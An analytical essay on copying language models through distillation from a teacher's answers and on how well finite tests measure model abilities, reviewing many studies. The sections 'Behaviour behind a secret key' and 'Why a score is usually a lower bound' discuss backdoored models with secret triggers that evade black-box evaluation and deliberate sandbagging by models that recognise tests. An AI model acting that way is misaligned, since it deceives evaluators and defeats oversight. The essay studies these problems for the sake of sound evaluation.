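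Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found signs that training on a model's answers copies its abilities only partially. They trained several open models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to grade the results. Plain imitation raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.0 to 50.6 on unseen prompts from the same set. On three other sets of prompts, its score fell from 49.1 to 48.2 on one, stayed at 49.4 on another, and fell from 50.0 to 49.7 on the third. This is only modest evidence, because the differences are small and two of the trained models, from Meta's Llama family, improved on all four sets.

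A teacher can also have abilities that never show in its answers. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. A little more training on Korean text quickly restored it, so much of the ability had remained in the weights. The researchers then trained a new student, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's full output probabilities. The student acquired the English, but it learned Korean much more slowly afterwards than the suppressed model had, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any. This suggests that the hidden ability had mostly failed to transfer.

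The usual reply is that copiers can ask for what they want. Gathering 1,000 examples of Ottoman land registers from ordinary traffic would take about 20 million requests, while asking directly takes 1,000. The student also keeps most of what it learned in earlier training, so it still has some ability outside the area the queries cover. Poor coverage hurts the copy most in areas where the teacher is far ahead of the student and that the copier didn't think to ask about.

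Some apparent failures of coverage may also be failures of the training method. Chi and colleagues used the same GPT-5-Chat answers in a method that gives each student feedback on its own answers, and every student improved on all four sets of prompts. The idea of giving such feedback comes from research on a different weakness of imitation.

### Small errors in long tasks

A single answer can run to thousands of tokens, and an AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a job. If a student has an independent 1% chance of departing from the teacher at each step, it has about a 37% chance of matching the teacher for 100 steps in a row (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37) and less than a 1% chance of doing so for 500.

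Many departures from the teacher's text are harmless, such as using one synonym instead of another. The dangerous ones put the student in situations the teacher never got into, so the training data contain no example of what to do next. Someone who has learned to drive only by watching a good driver has never seen how to get back onto the road after drifting off it. Language models face this problem because ordinary distillation trains them to continue the teacher's text, but in use they have to continue their own. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias.

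*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the harm a student's mistakes can do when one leads to others. Let ε be the student's chance of a mistake per step in situations the teacher would reach, and T the number of steps. The student makes its first mistake at any particular step with probability at most about ε, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. This gives at most about ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly T²ε/2, wrong steps on average, which is within the paper's general bound of T²ε on the student's extra loss. If ε is 0.1%, a student that never recovers gets an average of about 5 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

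*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the best-known remedy. The student attempts the task, and the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would take. The researchers add these labels to the training data, retrain the student and repeat. The student's extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the student reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over afterwards.

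If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task. With u at 3 and ε at 0.1%, the bound is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T and the correction may not help.

An API customer can do something similar by sending the student's attempts to the teacher for comment. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, had the teacher compare its own solutions with the student's and write a marking scheme, which it then used to grade the student's attempts. They trained a small Qwen model to earn higher grades. With a larger Qwen model as the teacher, these were the scores on a 2024 mathematics competition:

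| Model or training method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Student before training | 24% |
| Imitation of the teacher's answers | 27% |
| Teacher's token probabilities on the student's attempts | 48% |
| Teacher's marking schemes for the student's attempts | 63% |
| Teacher | 76% |

Both kinds of feedback on the student's own work did far better than imitation, and the better of the two used only text. But Hong and colleagues did not vary the length of the tasks, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from stopping errors from compounding. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the marking schemes added 41 points on the same competition but less than two points on tests of science, health advice and instruction-following.

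Chi and colleagues needed only one set of answers from the teacher. They trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers the discriminator rated as more like the teacher's. Because the discriminator trained alongside the student, it could adjust to the student's latest mistakes.

The 37% figure can also be challenged because it assumes the error rate stays at 1% however long the task is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied students trained with the usual logarithmic loss on complete demonstrations by a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation. If the student's network can represent the teacher exactly and uses the same weights at every step, the upper bound on its shortfall in whole-task success shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number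 of demonstrations, and doesn't depend on the length of the task. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error per step can fall as the task gets longer. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

But a copier often wants a student smaller than the teacher, and such a student may be unable to represent the teacher exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can then grow with length again. Even if some student of the chosen type is within a squared distance ε² of the teacher, ordinary training can produce one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, where H is the length of the text. They also prove that no method that simply adds up a loss for each token can avoid this growth in every case, even if the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. Copying long tasks is therefore riskier when the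 student is much less capable than the teacher.

### The same answers from different workings

A student can match the teacher on every recorded question and still follow a different rule. Suppose a copier asks a teacher whether each year from 1901 to 2099 is a leap year. The teacher applies the full rule, that a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. All 199 answers also fit the shorter rule "divisible by 4". A student that learns the shorter rule gets every one of these years right but gets 2100 wrong. Choosing the simplest rule that fits the data, as people often recommend, leads to this mistake.

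Lee and colleagues produced a similar gap in real networks. They took a model that knew English and Korean and trained it, on text in both languages, to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean until the difference was close to zero. They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the one that had once known the language learned it much faster. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. The models were small, with about 100 million parameters in the language experiment, but the results show that models with nearly identical outputs can differ greatly in how quickly they learn.

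A copier who wants only accuracy may not care about any of this. If the teacher and student are each right on 95% of new questions that have one correct answer, they must agree on at least 90% of them, however each model reaches its answers. More varied questions also rule out more of the wrong rules, and one question about the year 1900 would have ruled out the shorter leap-year rule. But the copier has to think of asking it, and good results on familiar questions do not guarantee 95% accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

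### The parts of a system that stay behind

The system behind an API may follow hidden instructions, look things up in a database, run code, or do reasoning that the customer cannot see. A student model trained on the final answers does not acquire the database or the code interpreter, but it may learn to produce answers that look as if it had used them.

Let x be the question, y the answer, and r whatever the system looked up. The most a student can learn from questions and answers alone is

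p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r),

which averages over everything the system might have found. Suppose the question is always "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" and the system repeats an up-to-date forecast, which predicted rain on 30% of the days when the copier asked. A perfect imitator says "yes" 30% of the time, whatever the day. If forecasts keep the same pattern, it agrees with them only 58% of the time, since 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not help.

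Hidden instructions are easier to imitate. If they are the same in every exchange, they affect all the answers, and the student learns their effects. But the answers don't necessarily show how the teacher would behave under different instructions.

A student could in principle learn to answer without seeing the teacher's hidden reasoning if the teacher looks nothing up, because the question and the teacher's weights then determine the probability of each answer. But the student would have to find its own way from question to answer, and in OpenAI's sample response the hidden reasoning made up 86% of the output. If the teacher's choices depend on information the student can't see, the student may be unable to represent the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues expect errors to grow with length in this situation, among others.

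A copier can replace many of the missing parts. Search engines and code interpreters are ordinary products. When the customer's own software runs the tools, the API has to send it each tool request, so the student can learn from those requests too. The student can also write its own reasoning, and the copier can reward attempts that reach the teacher's answer or, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments, earn a good grade from the teacher. A private database is much harder to replace, but in that case part of the service the customer paid for came from outside the model.

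### What survives of the three claims

The claim that answers can measure a model's abilities holds up best against these objections. An examiner with the secret key can grade a pseudorandom function's answers even though nobody could copy the function from them, and anyone can count how often a system finishes a long task. Limited coverage and compounding errors restrict what a student model learns, but they don't stop a tester from grading the teacher. Differences in mechanism do weaken the claim when the tester wants to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs or after more training. If a system has hidden components, the score measures the whole system rather than the model alone.

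Compounding errors weaken the narrow copying claim when tasks are long and the student is much less capable than the teacher. Hidden components weaken it when the answers depend on information the student can't get. Pseudorandom functions show that the claim can't be true of every possible teacher, but they give little reason to doubt it for skills that developers themselves obtained by training on examples. Objections about coverage and mechanism weaken the claim less, because it concerns only new tasks of the kinds the copier sampled.

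Everything that damages the narrow claim also damages the broad one, and coverage and mechanism count directly against it.

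## How well a finite number of tests measures an ability

A tax helpline wants to know how often a model would answer its callers' questions correctly. It draws m questions at random from its records, asks the model each one, and marks the answers 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved that the average mark differs from the true success rate by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). To be 95% sure that the average is within two percentage points of the true rate, the helpline therefore needs ln(40)/(2 × 0.02²) questions, or about 4,600.

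The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or on how many different questions callers could ask, so 4,600 questions are enough whether the model has a billion weights or a trillion. Reducing the error from two points to one takes about 18,400 questions. Because Hoeffding's formula holds for any success rate, it usually gives more questions than necessary. For an error of two points, the approximation that pollsters use gives about 2,400 questions when the success rate is near 50%, and about 860 when it is near 90%, where results vary less.

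The guarantee requires the questions to be independent draws from the distribution the helpline cares about. Rewording fifty questions to make 4,600 would give little more information than the original fifty. Using the right distribution matters even more. Suppose the model gets 95% of simple questions and 60% of business questions right, and the records contain nine simple questions for every business one. Its score on questions drawn from those records will be about 91.5%, but if next year's callers ask equal numbers of each, its success rate will be 77.5%. Drawing more questions from the old records would make the estimate of the first figure more precise without bringing it closer to the second.

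### Predicting one score from others

Testing fifty kinds of task separately, with 4,600 questions each, would take 230,000 questions. But testers can often use far fewer, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

Psychologists have long used a similar pattern in people. In item response theory, the chance that someone answers a question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers report scores. Their formula is

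score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses to produce probabilities. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The scores depend on C and D only through their difference, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero and its slope to one. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, in its "high" setting, has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula would give scores of about 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

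The formula fit fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, although those scores had been used to fit it. A stricter test used the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a chosen success rate. Ho and colleagues related capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, then tested the result on the rest. The single capability number accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

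One number can't capture all of a model's abilities, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A customer choosing a model to write software would want to see results from a programming test as well as the overall number.

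*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) had already found such patterns, describing the performance of about 100 public models with a small number of underlying capabilities. Simpler tests then predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. Researchers have not settled on how many underlying capabilities there are. Zhou and colleagues review one study that found three, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and another that found a single general factor.

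All these methods use information from other models, so they reduce the number of tests needed only if the new model resembles the old ones. A student trained on a narrow set of answers might not resemble them. It could score very well on programming and still be poor at nearly everything that usually goes with programming.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by describing the questions instead. It defines 18 scales for what a question demands, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge, and complications such as length. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1,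 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one would predict failure because the model's second ability is below what the question demands.

For each of 15 models, they trained a small program to forecast whether the model would answer a question correctly, using these ratings and how hard the answer was to guess. They measured the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect forecasts score 1.

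| Questions being forecast | Demand ratings | Language model trained on the questions' text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings were no better than the text on familiar tasks, but their performance fell less on unfamiliar ones. The drop was still considerable, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of very difficult questions and to combinations of demands missing from the training questions. They also found that a smaller set of questions, chosen mainly by removing those with redundant ratings, gave nearly the same ability profiles.

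*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Microsoft's web page about it, *ADeLe*, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure needs care because in the 2025 version, 0.88 was GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. The page also gives a good reason to distrust any single score for "reasoning", since the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one.

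### Guarantees across several settings

Correlations among existing models are useful but may not hold for the next one. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study what a tester can guarantee about any model. They start with averages, as in Hoeffding's case, but for several "environments" at once. An environment is a distribution of questions, such as those that reach a particular helpline.

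If the environments have no questions in common, the tester has to test each one separately. For example, a model might face one question in each environment and answer it correctly with a probability slightly above or slightly below one half, chosen by a separate coin toss for each environment. The results in one environment then carry no information about another, so the tester needs about 1/ε² tests in each, where ε is the permitted error, and about m/ε² tests for m environments. Finding only the worst environment takes no fewer tests, because any of them might be the worst.

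Old test results can still measure performance on a new mix of questions if the old and new questions overlap. The tax helpline's old records contain 10% business questions and its future calls will contain 50%, so the helpline counts each business result five times and each simple one five-ninths of a time. On average, this gives the right answer for next year, but the estimate is noisier because a few heavily weighted results can move the total a lot.

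A quantity called the χ² divergence measures that price. It is the average, over questions in the pool, of (weight − 1)². For the helpline it is 0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × (4/9)², or about 1.8. The tester can reduce the problem by choosing a better pool, for instance one with more business questions. Wu and colleagues define V as the largest divergence of any environment from the pool, for the pool that makes this largest value as small as possible. They prove that a number of tests proportional to

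(1 + V) · ln(m/δ)/ε²

is enough to estimate the average in every environment, where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

The number of tests needed now grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments. For example, if there are twenty types of question and each environment uses ten of them equally often, there are 184,756 possible environments. If the tester draws from all twenty types equally, every weight is 0 or 2 and each divergence is 1. Hoeffding's bound, adjusted for the larger weights, then shows that about 79,000 tests are enough to keep the error within two percentage points in all the environments at once, with 95% confidence. Testing each environment separately, with 4,600 questions each, would take about 850 million tests.

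Wu and colleagues also show that the logarithm is unavoidable, even for testers who choose each question based on earlier results. Dependence on V is unavoidable for a broad class of methods, but whether this is true of every method is an open question. The larger practical difficulty is that the tester must know which questions each environment contains and how often each occurs. A helpline can estimate this from its records, but the seller of a general-purpose chatbot knows much less about what people will ask next year.

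### Rules that allow no exceptions

Some claims about ability cover every case, not just the average. A bank that wants software to add any two numbers correctly will not be satisfied with 99.99% accuracy. A random sample of tests is poor evidence that the software is right in every case.

Wu and colleagues consider a tester who must estimate how many of the 2^n possible inputs a small logic circuit with n input bits gets wrong. They compare a perfect circuit with one that fails only on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, from a to b, where a is chosen at random. Building in this flaw takes only two comparisons, which check whether the input is at least a and at most b.

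Both circuits give the same results until the tester hits the run, so earlier answers don't help the tester choose where to look next. The chance that T queries hit the run is at most T(2M + 1)/2^n. If that chance is a quarter or less, the tester will usually find no errors in either circuit. No single estimate can be within M of both 0, the true count for the perfect circuit, and 2M + 1, the true count for the flawed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that with so few queries, no method can guarantee an estimate within M of the true count, even with a success probability of only two-thirds.

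For the addition of two 32-bit numbers, n is 64. With M set to a million, the theorem still applies to a tester who makes 2.3 trillion queries. That number is many times the length of a full description of the circuit, yet the tester can still miss a flaw whose exact location can be given by two 64-bit numbers.

This is consistent with the results about averages. A user who typed random sums would meet the flaw about once in nine trillion attempts, so a tester who reports an accuracy of almost exactly 100% is right. But the tester can't conclude that every answer is correct. After 3,000 random sums without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

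Certification is easy when any wrong program must fail on a large share of inputs. A parity function reports whether an odd number of switches in some subset are on, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that a program computes some parity function, twenty random tests will miss a wrong one only about once in a million times. Whether a rule can be certified therefore depends on what the tester knows about how errors are spread across inputs.

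Wu and colleagues proved their impossibility results for circuits and expect similar ones for neural networks. Their results also describe the worst case. A language model that adds badly usually gets worse as the numbers get longer, and a tester who knows this can sensibly look for errors by concentrating on long numbers, though this can't show that none are left.

### Behaviour behind a secret key

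Someone may also hide a behaviour on purpose. For example, a model could act normally unless the prompt contains a secret 40-bit key, such as eight characters from an alphabet of 32. There are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. A tester who tries 16 million random keys has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of finding the right one. An even chance would require about 550 billion tries, which would take 17 years at a thousand per second.

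The tester's average scores are still accurate for ordinary use, because ordinary users don't type the key either. But a person who knows the key gets the hidden behaviour every time.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, tries to turn this kind of example into general limits. Let ε be the share of test prompts that set off a trigger, δ the share of prompts in real use that do, and L the difference in average loss between triggered and untriggered prompts. Suppose one model is safe and another behaves identically except when triggered. A set of m random tests contains no trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m, and in that case the two models produce the same record. Their true losses differ by at least δL, so the tester must be wrong about at least one of them. Srivastava proves that the expected error, in the worse of the two cases, is at least (δL/4)(1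 − ε)^m. If the trigger occurs in 1 test prompt in 10,000 but in 20% of real use, and L is 1, this lower bound is still about 4.5 percentage points after 1,000 tests.

The result is sound, but it adds little to the condition that tests must come from the distribution of interest. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather and then driven in snow, a problem that can be fixed by testing it in snow.

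The paper gives much weaker support than its abstract suggests for the claim that testers remain blind even when they choose their own questions. The theorem for such testers places the trigger at random, so on average it is as rare in real use as in the tests. The guaranteed error is then only (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points with the numbers above, which few people would mind. Srivastava explains that a large gap requires somebody who knows where the triggers are.

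The paper's cryptographic theorem describes a model that misbehaves on a pair of inputs (x, π) whenever f(π) = x, where f is a one-way function that only the holder of a secret can reverse. Whoever holds the secret can make a working pair for any x. The tester has neither the secret nor a way to compute f. According to the proof, such a tester would have to reverse f, compute it, or guess blindly to find such a pair.

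That argument has a gap. Textbook RSA, a standard example of such a function, encrypts the number 1 to 1 under every key, so anyone could set off the trigger by trying the pair (1, 1). A pseudorandom function avoids the problem because its output on an untried input is unpredictable, and Srivastava notes that earlier researchers used one to plant backdoors. A determined builder can therefore still hide a behaviour that no feasible amount of outside testing will find.

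Two other parts of the paper are weaker. One proposition, about triggers that change the output only partly, assumes that the change is at least a certain size, but its proof treats the change as at most that size. The paper also argues that looking inside a model gets around the limits, but the comparison is unfair because only the tester with inside access can draw samples from real use. Even with a perfect internal detector, the theorem requires about 247,000 such samples to estimate the risk to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. An outside tester who could give the model samples from real use and grade its answers would need about 4,600.

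Srivastava says that these are worst cases and do not show that ordinary trained models contain hidden triggers. They matter greatly to someone who must certify that a model will never do a particular thing, but much less to a customer who wants to know how well it translates contracts.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

When a model solves a hard problem that it hasn't seen before and was unlikely to solve by guessing, the tester learns that it can solve such problems. A failure is more ambiguous, because the prompt may have been unclear, or the model may have lacked a tool it needed, reached a length limit or refused to answer. Elicitation is the work of removing such obstacles through better prompts, tools or further training, but testers can't be sure they have removed them all.

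The number of attempts can matter as much as the prompt. A model that solves a programming problem 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. If the user can run each program to see whether it works, 89% is the more useful figure. A tester who allows one attempt and reports 20% is also correct, but is measuring how often a single attempt succeeds.

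Scores can also be too high, either because the questions were in the model's training data or because it guessed well. On a test with four options per question, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest will score about 70%. So a score can fairly be called a lower bound only after the tester has dealt with leaked questions and lucky guesses.

More troublingly, a model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, which would hide the ability from testers who don't have the password. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test of a dangerous skill and answer badly even if no developer trained it to do so.

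Test results can reveal crude sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. On 100 questions with two options each, a model that guesses at random will get 30 or fewer right only about once in 25,000 tests, so a score of 30 suggests that the model can identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. Failing easy questions while passing hard ones is also suspicious. But a model that guessed at random whenever it recognised the subject would score about 50, the same as a model without the ability.

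Further training is a stronger tool than prompting. If a model could do a task but holds back, rewarding it for success on similar tasks will often bring the ability out. This works less well if the training tasks don't resemble the ones on which it holds back, or if the people who grade the answers can't tell a good one from a mediocre one. An API customer often can't train the model at all and has to rely on prompts. (The provider may also have altered the answers.)

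### Tests that are too easy

A perfect score sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model completes all 100 tasks in a test, its true success rate on such tasks could easily be 97.5% or 99.9%, and the score doesn't measure how it would do on harder ones. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks reach this state, called saturation, within years or even months of their release.

The S-shaped curve shows why a test loses its usefulness well before models reach 100%. A small gain in ability raises a model's score about thirteen times as much when it succeeds half the time as when it succeeds 98% of the time. Measuring its ability to a given precision therefore takes about thirteen times as many questions at 98% as at 50%. Near 100%, a few mistakes in the answer key can also outweigh the remaining differences between models. A test that is far too hard can't distinguish between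 models either. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems.

Testers need far fewer questions if they choose ones near the model's level, but such questions are running out for the strongest models. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Running those tasks again would give a more precise success rate on them, but it would not show how much longer a task the model could finish. Testers would need longer tasks for that, and someone would have to pay skilled people to do them first to find out how long they take.

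## What student models have gained from a teacher's answers

Training experiments test the copying claims directly. A good one reports three scores on the same test: the student's before training, the student's after it, and the teacher's. The share of the gap that the training closed is then

(after − before) / (teacher − before).

A student that improves from 20% to 27% when its teacher scores 31% has closed about 64% of the gap. Without the student's score before training, we can't distinguish what it learned from the teacher from what it could already do.

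### The first imitators of ChatGPT

In early 2023, researchers at Stanford trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA, on 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Other imitation models followed within weeks, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Their main training set was ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, in amounts ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers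 as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Standard tests of exam knowledge, programming and factual recall gave a very different result. The students did no better than before training, and sometimes worse, however much conversation data they had. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT for 6,000 short factual questions and answers and trained on those instead, the scores on Natural Questions, a test of that kind, went up:

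| Training data | 7-billion student | 13-billion student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Mixed conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed 36% of the gap for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one. This supports the narrow copying claim and counts against the broad one. But answer format may explain part of both changes. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a student trained on chat logs to answer in paragraphs will lose points even when its paragraph contains the right answer, and one trained on short answers will gain some.

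The raters had mostly noticed style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, untrained LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the student with the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time. The students also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and its habit of declining unpleasant requests. GPT-4, which the researchers also tried as a rater, rated the students about as generously as the people did, so a later experiment that relies on a language model for its grades may overrate its students too.

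Gudibande and colleagues concluded that starting with a better base model (the model before imitation training) improves a student far more than adding imitation data does. They noted that they had tried only simple ways of collecting answers and training on them.

Later in 2023, Microsoft researchers described Orca, a student with 13 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers. They reported that it matched ChatGPT on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. Explanations can help by breaking a problem into simpler steps. A student given only 408 as the answer to 17 × 24 has to find a method for itself, but if the record also contains 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, the student may already be able to do every step.

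### Students of a reasoning model

The strongest evidence for copying comes from models that write long reasoning traces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained largely by reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the model more likely to write solutions like those that scored above their group's average. An early version trained only in this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

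DeepSeek then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples from R1. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest were general tasks such as writing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek also ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the 32-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 72.6%, a difference of nearly eight problems out of 30.

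The way the training scores solutions may account for part of this difference. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16, and one that solves it once in a thousand tries has less than a 2% chance. A weak model therefore learns little from its own attempts at hard problems, whereas it can learn from every solution a teacher writes.

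The comparison excludes the cost of making R1, so it shows that copying works once a teacher exists, but not that copying is a cheaper way to produce the ability from scratch. It also didn't settle how much reinforcement learning can do for small models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, reports that other groups then worked to improve this. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could read all of its reasoning, which a customer of a closed service usually can't do.

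For a short time, some customers could see the reasoning traces of a closed Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected these traces through the model's API for 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, then cut the set to 1,000. They dropped most of the questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, then chose from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

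The s1 paper compares its student model, also called s1, with other models that learned from reasoning traces. The comparison uses MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
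| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | – | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Gemini scored 60.0 on AIME, so training on 1,000 examples closed 70% of the gap between s1 and its teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues then raised the student's score to 56.7 with a method that didn't use the teacher. Whenever the student generated a signal to stop reasoning, their software replaced it with the word "Wait", which often led the student to find its mistakes.

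The number of examples seems to matter less than one might expect. DeepSeek's student had 47 times as many examples from R1 as Bespoke-32B did, and solved about three more AIME problems out of 30. Training s1 on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over training it on the chosen 1,000. The choice of examples mattered a great deal, since picking 1,000 at random, only by length, or only by variety made the AIME score about 30% worse on average. With so few test problems, any single comparison in the table could easily be off by a problem or two.

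### Teaching an ability or bringing it out

A thousand worked problems are a tiny amount of mathematics compared with what a 32-billion-parameter model was already trained on. A grader used by Muennighoff and colleagues also marked only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions correct. A student that improves this much from examples that are wrong nearly half the time probably already had most of the mathematics. It more likely learned to work at length, try another approach when one fails, and check the result than learned mathematical facts.

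*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a small number of a teacher's examples improved a base model more than reinforcement learning did. The student's text contained more logical connectives and human-sounding remarks, and the student more often tried several approaches and commented on its own progress.

Researchers test whether training taught a model a new ability or only brought out an existing one by letting the model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a base model's pass@1 on a problem is 5%, its pass@64 is 96%, so in a sense it could already solve the problem. Training that raises pass@1 to 60% makes the model more reliable, which matters to users, but hardly changes which problems it can solve given many attempts. If a student solves problems that its base model misses in hundreds of attempts, the training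 probably taught it something new.

By this measure, R1's answers added to what the student could do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at up to 256 attempts per problem. The student stayed well ahead throughout that range. A version of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning did not go beyond what the base model could already solve. The paper concludes that the student had learned new patterns of reasoning from R1.

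*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) agrees that distillation widens the range of questions a model can answer, but attributes the gain in DeepSeek's student to new knowledge in the 800,000 samples rather than new ways of reasoning. It bases this on a comparison of the base model, DeepSeek's student and a third model, which was trained on a teacher's answers only to questions the base model could already get right in some attempts. The third model's training data therefore contained the teacher's way of reasoning but little new knowledge.

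I put less weight on this second explanation because the two students differed in more than the questions. One was a public model trained on a very large private collection, and the other was a small experiment.

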